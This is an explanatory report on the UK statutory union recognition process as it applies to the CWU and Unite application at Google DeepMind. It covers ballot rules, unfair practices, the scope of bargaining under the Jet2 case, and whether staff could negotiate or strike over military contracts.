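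DeepMind's plan to amend its lifelong ban on criticising the company is a less obvious case. The change would benefit staff and may come while the application is in progress. But the company has an explanation unrelated to the application, since Sofia Liguori's disclosure of the ban brought it bad publicity.

An employer can still discipline workers for misconduct or poor performance during a recognition case, as long as its purpose is not to affect the result. Supporting the union does not protect a worker from discipline for threatening colleagues or for campaigning in working time without permission.

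### What an employer may still say

An employer may argue strongly against recognition and need not present the other side. It may say, for instance, that higher pay or less flexible working would harm the business and make jobs less secure, if it can tie the claim to the company's likely performance.

DeepMind's management could argue that collective bargaining would slow decisions in a fast-moving field, but it should not say that it will cut jobs or move work simply because staff choose a union. If it told researchers that their team would move to California after a yes vote, the unions would have strong grounds for a complaint.

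Managers should be especially careful in small meetings, where people may feel pressured. They should not normally make anyone attend a small campaign meeting, and they should not ask people whether they support the union. Union campaigners should not ask colleagues how they will vote either. They need permission before visiting anyone at home, and repeatedly approaching someone who is not interested can amount to harassment.

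Under the draft code, people who campaign on behalf of either side should make their role clear if colleagues might not realise it, and consultants should say who hired them. This could be awkward for DeepMind's anonymous organisers. They can support the union privately, but anyone the CWU or Unite authorised to campaign among colleagues would be expected to tell those colleagues about their role. The unions could leave more of the campaigning to their paid officials, but the campaign would then sound less like it came from DeepMind's own staff.

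### Complaints and remedies

Under the old rules, the CAC could uphold a complaint only if it also found that the unfair practice had affected how people voted, or was likely to. This was hard to show when the ballot was secret and workers might be reluctant to give evidence against their employer. The CAC now has to decide only whether the unfair practice took place.

Either side can complain about the campaign while the application is in progress, or up to five working days after voting ends. If a ballot closed on Friday 12 March 2027, the deadline would be Friday 19 March.

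If the CAC upholds a complaint, it must declare that the accused party used an unfair practice. It can also order that party to limit the damage, for example by sending a correction to everyone who received a threatening message, and it can hold a fresh ballot.

The CAC can go further against a party that disobeys such an order, commits a second unfair practice, uses violence or dismisses a union official. If the employer is at fault and the bargaining unit is settled, the CAC can declare the union recognised even if the union has not won a ballot. If the union is at fault, the CAC can declare that the union is not entitled to recognition.

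### The reported conduct at DeepMind

The unions cannot base an unfair practice complaint on anything Google did before acceptance. Most of what it reportedly said would have been lawful afterwards too. In May it publicly stressed direct dialogue with employees, and management sent company-wide messages about the union bid. An employer may do both during a recognition case.

The same is true of management's reported argument that unions are undemocratic. It is an opinion and threatens nobody. The unions could answer it by explaining how they elect their leaders. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn thought the argument had failed.

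In November the DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company respected employees' right "to make an informed decision about whether or not to join a union", according to Bot Mutiny. He added that it had listened to both supporters and opponents. That is a moderate position for an employer, but the company has not explained how it learned who was opposed. Some staff may have volunteered their views. Once the union's application is accepted, managers would be ignoring the department's advice if they asked staff which side they were on, and breaking the law if they pressured anyone to reveal their vote.

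The most serious allegation is that HR reprimanded employees who tried to get round restrictions on internal discussion. If this happened after acceptance, a CAC panel would have to decide whether HR was enforcing an ordinary rule about company systems or trying to discourage support for the union. The panel would probably ask whether Google had enforced the rule as strictly before the union campaign, and whether it treated the union's opponents the same way.

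## Recognition by membership or by ballot

Once the parties or the CAC have settled the bargaining unit, the CAC must decide whether the unions have enough support in it. If most of the workers belong to the CWU or Unite, the CAC will normally declare the unions recognised without a vote. Otherwise it must hold a secret ballot, which the unions win if more people vote yes than no.

Many cases end without a ballot. In 2025/26 the Central Arbitration Committee recorded 16 recognitions without a ballot, 19 voluntary agreements and 11 ballots.

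### When membership is enough

To avoid a ballot, the unions need more than half of the workers in the unit to be members, which means at least 501 people in a unit of 1,000 or 601 in a unit of 1,200. If Google disputes the unions' figures, a CAC case manager can compare the lists of members and workers again, as at the acceptance stage.

Even with a majority, the unions would face a ballot if any one of three conditions applied:

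- The CAC is satisfied that a ballot would be in the interests of good industrial relations.
- A significant number of the union members in the unit give the CAC credible evidence that they do not want the union to bargain for them.
- Evidence about how people joined, or how long they have been members, raises doubts about whether a significant number of them want the union to bargain for them.

The condition about good industrial relations leaves the panel the most room for judgement. If the unions had 510 members in a bargaining unit of 1,000, Google could argue that only a vote would persuade the other 490 that the outcome was fair. The unions could reply that a contested campaign would set colleagues against each other.

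Members who oppose collective bargaining can tell the CAC in confidence. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the case manager may check that they work in the unit and belong to the union, but does not identify them to the panel or the employer. DeepMind may well have such members, since someone can join a union for legal advice or help in a grievance and still prefer to negotiate their own salary, especially a researcher whom other laboratories want to hire.

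The condition about how people joined could matter if the unions recruit quickly after acceptance. They can count new members who were already working in the unit on 12 November, but if 200 people joined in the fortnight before the count, perhaps on an offer of free membership, Google could ask the panel to examine why they joined. The 98% vote in spring would help the unions because it shows that the CWU members who took part wanted recognition, but it is not evidence about people who joined later or belong only to Unite.

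### How the ballot works

If the unions do not have a majority, the CAC notifies both sides that it intends to hold a ballot. The unions then have ten working days, counting the day they receive the notice, to call it off, either alone or jointly with Google if the two sides have reached an agreement. The CAC can extend this period only if both sides ask it to. After that period, neither side can stop the ballot by withdrawing, even if the unions expect to lose.

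The CAC appoints a "qualified independent person" from a government-approved list of bodies to run the vote. Workers vote on whether they want the CWU and Unite to conduct collective bargaining on their behalf. Because the unions applied jointly, workers cannot vote for one and against the other.

Voting must take place within 20 working days of the appointment of the independent person who runs the ballot, unless the CAC allows longer. The CAC chooses between a postal ballot and a workplace ballot after considering cost, practicality and the risk of unfairness or malpractice if people vote at work. It can combine the two only for special reasons, such as the nature of the work or where people do it. Schedule A1 does not list online voting. A postal ballot might suit DeepMind's engineers best, because many technology staff work partly from home and postal ballots are usually cheaper.

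Google would have to cooperate with the unions and the ballot organiser. Within ten working days, it would also have to give the CAC the names and home addresses of everyone entitled to vote, unless it had already supplied them. The CAC passes the addresses to the organiser, which can post the unions' leaflets to voters at the unions' expense but cannot give the unions the addresses. If Google failed in these duties and then disobeyed an order to put things right, the CAC could cancel the ballot and declare the unions recognised.

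The employer pays half the cost of the ballot, and the unions split the other half equally unless they agree otherwise. If a ballot cost £8,000, Google would pay £4,000 and each union would pay £2,000. The CAC doesn't charge for its own work.

The organiser reports the result to the CAC. The panel normally keeps it confidential for five working days after voting ends, the time in which either side can still complain of an unfair practice.

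### The winning rule before and after April 2026

Until 6 April 2026, a union had to win a majority of the votes in a ballot, and the yes votes had to come from at least 40% of all the workers in the bargaining unit. Parliament has abolished the 40% requirement, so a union now needs only a majority of those voting, though a tie still counts as a defeat.

The table shows how the two rules treat four possible results in a unit of 1,000.

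| Yes | No | Did not vote | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 290 | 400 | Union loses | Union wins |
| 390 | 10 | 600 | Union loses | Union wins |
| 410 | 390 | 200 | Union wins | Union wins |
| 450 | 460 | 90 | Union loses | Union loses |

With 310 votes to 290, the union has 51.7% of the votes but the support of only 31% of the unit. Under the old rule it would have needed 400 yes votes.

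A ballot in August 2026 shows how the old 40% threshold could matter in a small workplace. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision*, 26 of 54 workers voted, 22 for the union and four against. Those 22 were 40.7% of the unit. With one fewer yes vote, the union would still have easily won a majority of votes cast but fallen short of the threshold.

The change makes no difference to a union that loses the vote itself, as the GMB did at Amazon in Coventry.

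### Arguments over the 40% rule

Labour's 1997 manifesto, as quoted by Brightmine, referred to a "majority of the relevant workforce", which read literally would mean 501 yes votes in a unit of 1,000. Parliament has never set that requirement for a ballot. The 1999 Act required yes votes from a majority of those voting and from at least 40% of the workers in the unit.

The Labour government elected in 2024 wanted to simplify recognition. In the Commons debate of 12 March 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *2nd Allocated Day* (2025), the minister Justin Madders proposed a clause to introduce a new schedule of changes to the procedure.

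The government and the unions mainly argue that the 40% rule counted non-voters as no votes. Workers might miss a ballot because they were ill, on holiday or indifferent to the result, and each missing vote made the threshold harder to reach. An employer that expected to lose could therefore gain by encouraging opponents of recognition not to vote. In the table, the union with 390 votes to 10 would have lost under the old rule because 600 people did not vote. Supporters of the change also see no reason to hold unions to a higher standard than MPs, who do not need the support of 40% of their electorate.

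Employers object that a minority can now bind everyone else. In the example of 310 votes to 290, the 310 would commit 690 colleagues to collective bargaining, including 290 who voted against it. If only 110 people voted and split 60 to 50, 6% of the workforce would decide the matter. Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises employers, expects the Act to make recognition "significantly easier" to win (*Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions*, 2026).

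The unions can answer that every worker in the frozen unit has a vote, and that opponents now have a good reason to use it. Nobody has to join the union if it wins, and the employer can still reject its proposals. These replies do not fully answer the objection, because a worker who is happy to negotiate alone may lose something when a union negotiates instead. But the 40% rule was a poor remedy, because it rewarded opponents for not voting. A minimum turnout would have the same fault. If the law required half the unit to vote, opponents in a close contest could defeat the union by boycotting the ballot.

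The law still requires a majority of the whole bargaining unit to be union members when the CAC recognises a union without a ballot. The stricter standard makes sense there because workers who oppose the union have no chance to vote against it.

### Why the organisers want a high turnout

Two current DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the 1,200 people in the London office will vote, and that most of those will vote yes. The law does not require that turnout. If all 1,200 were in the unit and only 200 voted, 101 yes votes would be enough.

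A high turnout would make the result harder for Google to dismiss. The company can still reject what recognised unions ask for, so the unions will depend on visible support among staff. A union that wins with 101 votes in an office of 1,200 people will have trouble convincing management that it represents them.

Reaching the organisers' target would not by itself show broad support. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, those 301 votes would represent 25% of the office, well below the 480 votes that the old rule would have required. A higher turnout could also hurt the unions if most of the people they have not reached oppose recognition.

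### The CWU's defeat at Apple

The CWU recently lost a ballot at Apple's Cambridge shop after a case that lasted more than a year. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) gives the full sequence of events.

The CWU applied on 15 May 2025 and the panel accepted the application on 6 June. The two sides could not agree on the bargaining unit, so the panel decided it on 26 June. The CWU had wanted the unit to cover permanent staff below manager grade. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Unfair Practice Decision*, the union had left out "flexible working employees" because Apple employed them temporarily, but the panel included them.

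On 19 September the panel found that most of the unit were not union members and gave notice of a ballot. A dispute about access then held up the case. The CWU complained on 3 November that Apple was refusing to meet the standards in the official code of practice. At an informal meeting on 28 November, the panel chair said the panel could either rule on access before the ballot procedure began or start the procedure and let the union bring a formal complaint. The parties chose an early ruling, and the panel made its order on 26 January 2026 (Central Arbitration Committee, *Access Decision*, 2026).

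On 18 February, the CAC appointed Popularis to run the ballot. Staff could vote at the shop from 6 to 9 March or return postal papers by noon on 18 March. On 10 March, the CWU complained that Apple had used unfair practices.

The panel withheld the result while it considered the complaints, so that it could still order a remedy if it upheld them. It dismissed them on 19 May, finding that Apple had not used an unfair practice, though it understood why the union had raised them. The complaints would also have failed under the current test, which is easier to meet.

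The parties learned the result the same day. All 88 eligible workers had voted, and 17 were for recognition and 71 against. The CAC declared on 1 June 2026 that the CWU was not entitled to recognition.

### What Apple suggests for DeepMind

The CWU's application at Apple passed the old majority-support test in June 2025. In the ballot nine months later, the union won 19% of the votes on a turnout of 100%, so it would have lost under any of the voting rules.

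Several things could explain the fall. Apple had months to put its case, the panel had added flexible workers to the unit, some supporters may have left, and others may have signed or spoken in favour of the union without feeling strongly about it. A secret ballot cannot show which of these mattered most. But the organisers at DeepMind should be cautious about using their early support to predict a ballot result, particularly because they did not have to prove majority support to apply.

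A long dispute can also delay the vote after a union applies, as it did at Apple, where voting closed six months after the notice of a ballot and much of that time was spent on access. The October 2026 changes should make this delay less likely at DeepMind, because the parties have to deal with access soon after acceptance. If access and the bargaining unit are both in dispute, the panel will try to settle them at the same hearing.

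The result is a poor guide to how DeepMind's staff will vote. A shop with 88 workers is very different from a research organisation of more than 1,000, and the Cambridge campaign did not grow out of objections to military contracts. Results have varied even within Apple. GMB's *Apple Workers make history as first in UK to secure union recogntion* reports that workers at the Glasgow shop won recognition in November 2022 with two-thirds support. The two shops had the same employer and similar jobs, so the difference must have come from the people, the campaign or the timing.

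### When a ballot could take place

A ballot at DeepMind could not realistically close before late February 2027. The table assumes that the CAC tells the parties on Monday 7 December 2026 that it has accepted the application, that nobody gets an extension, and that the CAC takes a week to check membership before giving notice of a ballot. That check has no fixed period.

| Step | Google agrees to the proposed unit | CAC chooses a different unit |
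|---|---|---|
| End of the period for settling the unit | 7 January | 21 January |
| CAC confirms that the application is still valid | Not needed | 4 February |
| CAC gives notice of a ballot | 14 January | 11 February |
| Unions' last day to withdraw | 27 January | 24 February |
| CAC appoints the ballot organiser | 28 January | 25 February |
| Last day of voting | 25 February | 25 March |

If Google agreed to the unit before Christmas, voting could finish a few weeks earlier. But extensions are common, and recent cases have usually taken longer than the basic periods.

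Unite's case at Natures Grub took about four and a half months. The union applied on 22 January 2026, and the Central Arbitration Committee issued its *Form of Ballot Decision* (2026) on 18 March. Unite had lost by 8 June, the date of the Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). In Unite's case at Culina Logistics, the Committee first listed the application in January 2025 and had published its recognition decision by 21 July, about six months later.

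Disputes over the bargaining unit can take up much of this time. In UTAW's case for staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, Wiki Workers United expected a decision on the unit 15 weeks after the application.

A case can move quickly even when the workforce is large. Bidfood, a food distributor, ended its recognition of the GMB and Unite in January 2026, and by 17 June the unions had won a ballot covering more than 1,800 staff, according to GMB's *Five Guys and Manchester United workers keep union voice* (2026). But the unions had represented those workers for more than thirty years, which probably left less to argue about than at DeepMind.

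In a contested case, voting would probably close between late March and early July 2027 if the DeepMind panel took two to five months after acceptance to decide the unit, as in the Climbing Academy and Evtec cases. If the process took ten months from application to the end of voting, as it did at Apple, voting would close in September. A complaint of unfair practices could further delay the announcement of the result.

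The unions may not need a ballot if they reach majority membership or Google agrees to recognise them. If the CAC has not accepted the application by 7 December, all the dates in the table will be later.

### If the unions lose

If they lost, the CWU and Unite could not apply again for the same unit, or one substantially the same, for three years from the CAC's declaration. The CWU cannot apply again for Apple's Cambridge shop until June 2029. If the CAC declared a defeat at DeepMind on 1 June 2027, the unions would have to wait until 2 June 2030.

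Withdrawing before the ballot would let the unions reapply sooner, because the three-year wait would then run from acceptance. With acceptance on 7 December 2026, they could apply again from 8 December 2029, about six months earlier than after a defeat in June 2027. They would also avoid a published vote against them. The organisers will have ten working days after the notice of a ballot to decide, and will have to judge their support without being able to ask colleagues how they intend to vote.

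The bar does not stop Google from recognising the unions voluntarily, and it does not cover other unions. Prospect, for example, could make its own request and apply if it had enough members.

### If the unions win

For three years after a win, neither Google nor workers opposed to the unions could use derecognition, the ordinary procedure for ending recognition.

How recognition could later be ended depends on how the unions had won it. If they had won a ballot, either Google or workers in the unit could apply to the CAC to end recognition, and another ballot would decide. If the CAC had recognised the unions on membership alone, only Google could apply under the equivalent rules, and it would first have to show that fewer than half of the unit were still members. High staff turnover could make that easier to show, because new recruits do not automatically join the union. The CAC would still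 hold a ballot before ending recognition.

Reorganisation is the main gap in the three-year protection. Either side could ask the CAC at any time to reconsider the bargaining unit if a change in Google's structure or activities had made it inappropriate. Google could also apply on the ground that the unit no longer existed. Merging DeepMind with another division might give Google an argument, although the CAC could respond by defining a new unit. Google could not rely only on a substantial change in the number of workers until the three years were over.

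A voluntary agreement can provide similar protection if the parties make it after a formal request and before the last day for calling off the ballot. They must also jointly ask the CAC to stop considering the application. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the employer cannot then end it for three years, but the unions can end it at any time. Recognition without a formal request is not protected in this way. Bidfood had recognised its unions since before the statutory procedure existed, and the GMB says the company ended the arrangement in January 2026 with immediate effect.

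## What recognised unions could negotiate, including military work

DeepMind's staff began their campaign over military contracts, but the CAC can make Google bargain only on pay, hours and holidays. According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind now cites this limit to argue that staff could not use collective bargaining to decide whether they work on particular contracts or technologies.

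The staff want a collective agreement that lets them refuse projects for ethical reasons, especially technology that would help armies automate killing, or help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. The unions had expected doubts about the narrow scope of recognition. When they launched their Google-wide campaign in 2024, Unite's list of staff questions included "Isn't recognition for just pay, hours & holidays too limiting?"

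DeepMind is right about what the law can force it to discuss, but the company and the unions can bargain about anything else if both agree.

### Two definitions of collective bargaining

The 1992 Act defines collective bargaining twice. The general definition, in section 178, covers negotiations about:

- terms and conditions of employment, and physical working conditions
- hiring, dismissal and suspension, including suspension from particular duties
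- the allocation of work between workers or groups of workers
- discipline
- union membership
- facilities for union officials
- procedures for negotiating or consulting on any of these matters

For statutory recognition, paragraph 3 of Schedule A1 replaces the list in the general definition with "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". A right to refuse a project would fit easily into the general definition, because it concerns duties, the allocation of work and possibly discipline, but it is much harder to fit into paragraph 3.

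The bill that became the Employment Relations Act 1999 originally used the general definition, but the government deliberately narrowed it in committee. The minister, Michael Wills, called the three subjects "a minimalist selection, which both employer and union are likely to find restrictive". He thought the short list would encourage the two sides to make their own arrangements. For instance, a union that wanted to bargain about pensions might accept the employer's preferred terms on time off for union duties in return.

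Google and the unions could agree to negotiate over more than pay, hours and holidays, either before or after the CAC declared recognition. Paragraph 3 refers only to "matters" that the parties agree, so the added subjects could include military projects. But if the two sides could not agree how to negotiate, the CAC could impose a procedure only for pay, hours and holidays, and they would have to write their own for anything else.

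An employer can also recognise a union by accident, because recognition can arise from an unwritten arrangement (Lewis Silkin, 2026). If Google regularly negotiated with the unions about who works on military projects, the unions could argue that it had recognised them for that purpose. A cautious company might therefore listen to staff on the subject but avoid anything that looks like bargaining.

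### How the courts read the three words

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017), which concerned pilots' rosters. The CAC had recognised the pilots' union, BALPA, at Jet2 in November 2010, despite the company's strong opposition. The two sides could not agree on a method for negotiating, so the CAC imposed one in May 2011.

In its claim for 2014/15, BALPA proposed a detailed scheduling agreement to replace Jet2's rostering policy. It covered days off, standby duty, night work and the publication of rosters, and would have set up a joint committee to monitor them. Jet2 accepted that it had to negotiate on a few items, such as the number of days off in a year, but refused to discuss most of the rest.

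Jet2 argued that it had to negotiate only on proposals that would give individual pilots contractual rights. It said most of BALPA's rules could not do that, because an airline needs to change rosters at short notice. It also argued that the law covered only "core" questions of pay, hours and holidays, not the procedures around them. The High Court agreed with Jet2 in 2015, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed most of that decision.

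Lord Justice Underhill held that the test is what a proposal is about. Managers and union representatives are not lawyers, and they should be able to tell whether a proposal relates to hours without working out whether a pilot could enforce it in court. He also rejected the limit to core questions. If pay depends on a performance assessment, for example, the assessment procedure is part of how the employer sets pay. He accepted that the connection could sometimes be "too remote or indirect", which is a question of degree.

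The table shows how the court sorted some of BALPA's proposals.

| Jet2 had to negotiate | Jet2 did not have to negotiate |
|---|---|
| How far in advance it published rosters | A private lounge for pilots on airport standby |
| Whether days off fell at a pilot's home base | Travel to another airport before a shift |
| Swapping duties with a colleague | Temporary postings to other bases |
| Matching the rosters of couples | Compassionate, wedding and parental leave |
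| A joint committee to monitor rosters | |

The right-hand column is weaker authority than the left, because BALPA conceded those points or did not argue them.

The court's reasoning on swaps is unhelpful to DeepMind's staff. Underhill decided that swapping duties related to hours because a pilot who swaps usually wants to work at a different time, rather than do a different task. He took the same view of matching couples' rosters. An engineer who asks to leave a military project wants a different task and may not mind when they do it, so on this reasoning the request would probably fall outside the three subjects.

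His remarks on performance are more useful to the unions. If ratings affect pay at DeepMind, the unions could insist on negotiating how the company turns a rating into a bonus. They could propose that nobody should lose pay for declining military work. Google might object that this proposal was really about work allocation, and a court would have to decide how closely it was connected to pay.

The Court of Appeal left open whether private health insurance and a share scheme counted as pay. This matters more at DeepMind than at an airline because technology workers often receive shares as part of their compensation. If share awards don't count as pay, Google could refuse to negotiate on a valuable part of that compensation.

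### Testing the demands

The Jet2 case was about rosters, so applying it to DeepMind involves some guesswork. The table gives the likely position on five demands. The right-hand column lists narrower proposals that Google would probably have to discuss because they are close enough to pay or hours. Google could voluntarily agree to negotiate on any of the five demands.

| Demand | Could the law compel talks? | A related proposal within the three subjects |
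|---|---|---|
| End a military contract | No | Extra pay, or a limit on on-call hours, for staff who support the contract |
| Create an ethics body | Almost certainly not | A joint committee on how performance ratings affect pay |
| Let staff refuse projects | Probably not | No loss of pay or bonus for refusing |
| Reveal how customers use DeepMind's models | Probably not | Advance notice of projects that will change working hours |
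| Prevent layoffs caused by automation | No, though Google would have to consult on large-scale redundancies | Shorter hours for everyone as an alternative to job cuts |

#### Ending a contract

If a union could negotiate over military contracts because their revenue helps to fund salaries, it could negotiate over almost any business decision, and the limit to three subjects would mean very little. The choice of customers does not obviously fit even the general definition in section 178.

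A voluntary deal would also need negotiators with the authority to agree to it. The unions' legal counterpart is probably Google UK Limited, but other companies in the group may hold the contracts with the US and Israeli governments. In that case, British managers could not promise to end those contracts without the parent company's approval.

The unions might get further by asking Google to put its public position into an agreement. In April, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reproduces the statement. Google could easily accept that wording, but the two sides would then have to agree on what "appropriate" means, the issue over which Sofia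 Liguori resigned.

Even a written promise might be hard to enforce. Lewis Silkin explains that most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only", because the law presumes that the parties did not intend a legally enforceable contract. That presumption applies unless the agreement is in writing and includes a clause stating that it is enforceable. Google would be unlikely to accept such a clause in a promise about its customers.

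#### An ethics body

BALPA's proposed committee would have had at least two members from each side and met monthly. The court held that Jet2 had to negotiate about the committee because it would monitor the rosters that determined pilots' hours. DeepMind's unions could use the same argument for a committee on pay or working time, but not for one that reviewed military contracts.

Google could still agree to create an ethics body and give the unions seats on it. The parties would have to decide whether the body could see classified work, which might require security clearance, and whether it would review projects before or after Google signed the contracts.

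#### Refusing projects

A right of refusal is better suited to a collective agreement, because it concerns the duties of individual employees. Some terms of a collective agreement can become part of each worker's employment contract, often because the contract provides for this. An employee can then enforce those terms against the employer even if the union cannot.

The unions would have to draft the right carefully. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), cabin crew tried to enforce a collectively agreed minimum number of crew on each flight. The Court of Appeal held that individuals could not enforce it, because a few employees could then have stopped a flight by refusing to work. The court thought this would be so disastrous for the airline that the parties could not have intended it.

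Google could make a similar argument if five engineers refused to maintain a service that an army depended on. The unions would therefore want the agreement to state plainly that each employee may refuse such work and that this right is part of their contract. Google might ask for a notice period so that it had time to find a replacement.

They would also need to define a military project. An engineer who adapts Gemini for a classified network is clearly working on one, but a researcher who improves the general model may be contributing to all its uses, civilian and military. A clause wide enough to cover that researcher would let many DeepMind staff refuse their main work, and Google would be very unlikely to agree to it. A narrower clause would be easier to obtain but might protect only a few people.

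#### Transparency

Recognised unions have a legal right to information that they need for meaningful bargaining, if disclosing it would be good industrial relations practice. If the employer refuses, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to order disclosure. The CAC received ten such complaints in 2025/26. It closed nine, only one of them by a panel decision, and the parties settled most of the complaints with informal help from the panel chair.

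The right to information covers the subjects for which the employer recognises the union. DeepMind's unions could therefore ask for salary figures by grade, but would struggle to show that they needed to know how the Israeli military used a model. The 1992 Act also lets an employer withhold information if disclosing it would harm national security or if someone gave it to the employer in confidence, and both exceptions could apply to military work.

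If Google voluntarily agreed to bargain about project assignments, the unions would have a better claim to information about the projects. The exceptions would still apply, so staff might learn that a project served a defence customer without learning what the customer did with it.

#### Automation and layoffs

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. A promise not to dismiss people because of automation would concern termination of employment, which section 178 covers but paragraph 3 does not.

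The unions could still propose other ways to share out the work. For example, if AI tools let a team of 50 do its work with 40 people, the unions could ask for a four-day week for all 50, and Google would have to discuss it because it relates to hours. Google would probably also have to discuss using AI to score performance if the scores affected bonuses. It is less certain that Google would have to discuss severance pay, although an ordinary reading of "pay" might well include it.

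If Google consulted the unions on large-scale redundancies, they could question its reasons and suggest alternatives, but could not veto the plan.

### Agreeing how to negotiate

After a declaration of recognition, Google and the unions would have 30 working days to agree on a bargaining method, which covers who meets whom, how often, and what happens when they disagree. They could ask Acas for help. If they failed to agree, either side could apply to the CAC, which would have a further 20 working days to help them, or longer if both sides consented. If they still could not agree, the CAC would have to impose a method.

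For example, if the CAC declared the unions recognised on 5 March 2027, the first period would end on 20 April. If either side applied to the CAC the next day, the second period would end on 20 May.

When the CAC imposes a method, it must take into account the model the government published in *The Trade Union Recognition (Method of Collective Bargaining) Order 2000*, but it can depart from that model to suit the case. The model provides for a joint negotiating body, usually with three representatives from each side. The CWU and Unite would each be entitled to at least one seat. A member of the employer's side would chair the body for the first year and a member of the union side for the second, alternating after that.

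Google would have to send people who took the final decisions on pay, hours and holidays in the unit, or who could make recommendations directly to those who did. They would have to include the most senior person responsible for employment relations in the unit, unless that would be unreasonable. This would only partly address John Chadfield's complaint that management left the 2026 talks to HR, because Google could still send HR staff with the necessary authority and would not have to send anyone responsible for military contracts.

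Under the model, each year's negotiations have six steps:

1. The unions send a written claim with their reasons and main evidence. If the company has a fixed annual review date, they must do this at least a month beforehand. If they miss their deadline, they normally lose that year's round.
2. The two sides meet within ten working days.
3. Within another 15 working days, the employer accepts the claim in full or replies in writing. Its reply must estimate the cost of each part of the claim and explain the effects on the business and staffing, unless a legal exception lets it withhold the information.
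4. The two sides meet within ten working days to discuss the reply.
5. If they still disagree, they hold another meeting within ten working days. Each side may bring two more people.
6. If that fails, the two sides have five working days to consider asking Acas to conciliate.

If each step took the maximum time and needed only one meeting, the process would last 50 working days, or about ten weeks. No arbitrator decides the claim afterwards, and the employer may reject all of it as long as it has followed the procedure.

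Under the model, Google also could not change contractual terms affecting pay, hours or holidays between annual rounds without first discussing its proposals with the unions. It could not give another union, such as Prospect, the right to negotiate on the same subjects for the same workers.

Researchers could still negotiate individually with Google for terms that differed from the collective agreement. But Google could not offer employees a bonus, for example, to give up collective bargaining over their terms.

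### Enforcing the procedure

A method imposed by the CAC has the force of a contract unless the parties agree in writing that it should not. If Google refused to attend meetings or answer a claim, the unions could ask a court for an order of specific performance, which would require the company to follow the method. Disobeying that order could be contempt of court. The CAC does not enforce the method, and the unions could not claim damages for a breach.

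If the parties instead agree on a method themselves and one side fails to follow it, the other could return to the CAC. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC would again try to help them reach agreement, and could impose a binding method if they did not.

A court can make an employer negotiate, but the employer does not have to agree to anything. Underhill pointed out that Jet2 had confused negotiating with agreeing. The airline feared that BALPA's proposals would damage its business, but it remained free to reject them, or to accept them on condition that no pilot could enforce them.

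Google and the unions would probably agree their own bargaining method, since the CAC imposed only one in the two years to March 2026. But a determined employer can resist for years. BALPA won recognition at Jet2 in 2010, and it took until January 2017 to establish what the company had to discuss. BALPA also claimed that Jet2 had bypassed the imposed method when it awarded annual pay rises, but the High Court disagreed.

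### Other rights that come with recognition

Recognition gives a union several rights besides collective bargaining. An employer must inform and, where appropriate, consult a recognised union about large-scale redundancies and about transfers of all or part of the business to another employer. For example, if Google moved a DeepMind team to a different company, it might have to consult the unions about the effect on staff, but it would not need their consent.

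The unions could also ask for consultation on health and safety, and on learning and training needs. If the CAC imposed the bargaining method, Google would have a separate duty to consult the unions periodically about its training policy and plans, which could help staff who expect automation to change their jobs. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also provides for consultation on equality matters, which Lewis Silkin expected to begin in October 2026.

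Employees who serve as union officials can take reasonable paid time off for their duties and training. Under the model method, those on the negotiating body would also get paid time off for a two-hour meeting before each session and a full day to prepare the annual claim. Ordinary members can take reasonable unpaid time off for union activities, such as meetings. The 2025 Act adds a right to reasonable facilities for officials, which is also due to take effect in October 2026.

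These rights would let some of DeepMind's anonymous organisers work openly in a role the company had to accept. But paid time off is for duties connected with the subjects on which the employer recognises the union. A representative could spend a paid afternoon preparing a pay claim, but probably not planning a campaign against a Pentagon contract.

### Would recognition make a difference to military work?

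Recognition could help the staff win concessions on military work, because Google would have to take part in pay negotiations every year and the unions could offer to accept less pay in return. Suppose they claimed a 6% pay rise but offered to settle for 4% and a right to refuse military projects. Google could decline to discuss the right to refuse, but it would still have to answer the 6% claim. Google also has a practical reason to compromise because, according to Steinhorn, DeepMind's HR department worries about losing researchers.

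Regular meetings would also make it harder for management to ignore the issue of military work. In 2026 the organisers had to rely on Google agreeing to meet them, whereas recognised unions could obtain a court order if Google stopped attending. The unions could raise military work at any meeting, even if Google did not answer.

However, Google could make every concession on military work today without recognising a union, and it has chosen not to. If it lost a ballot, it might become more cautious and discuss only what the law required, as Jet2 did. Organisers would then spend their time on annual pay claims while the military contracts that led many of them to join the union continued.

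The unions would also have to negotiate for everyone in the bargaining unit. Some will support military work, and others will care more about their salaries. A union that gave up two percentage points of a pay rise for a right few people expected to use could lose members, which would weaken it in the next round of negotiations.

Staff have also got Google to change course without a recognised union, over Project Maven and over DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism. This suggests that publicity and the threat of losing staff can matter more than bargaining rights. But Google abandoned its 2018 pledge on weapons by changing a web page. A right to refuse military projects would be harder to remove if it were in employees' contracts, because changing a contract normally requires the employee's agreement. The unions have a realistic chance of negotiating such a right, but only if Google is willing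 to discuss it. They have much less chance of negotiating an end to Google's military contracts.

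## Strikes over military contracts

DeepMind's staff could strike even if Google refused to bargain over military work. They would not have to wait for the CAC to decide on recognition, because a British union can lawfully call a strike at a company that does not recognise it. But the law protects strikes only over certain subjects. A strike to make Google give up a military contract would probably be unlawful, while a strike for a right to refuse military projects would be more likely to be lawful.

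### The threatened research strikes

When the unions asked for recognition in May 2026, the CWU described a wider campaign of in-person protests and "research strikes". Nolan reported that employees would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini, but Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff around the world were "considering" research strikes and would withhold only work they expected to improve those products significantly.

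By early December, neither the unions nor the press had reported a research strike or a strike ballot at DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, the former researcher, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

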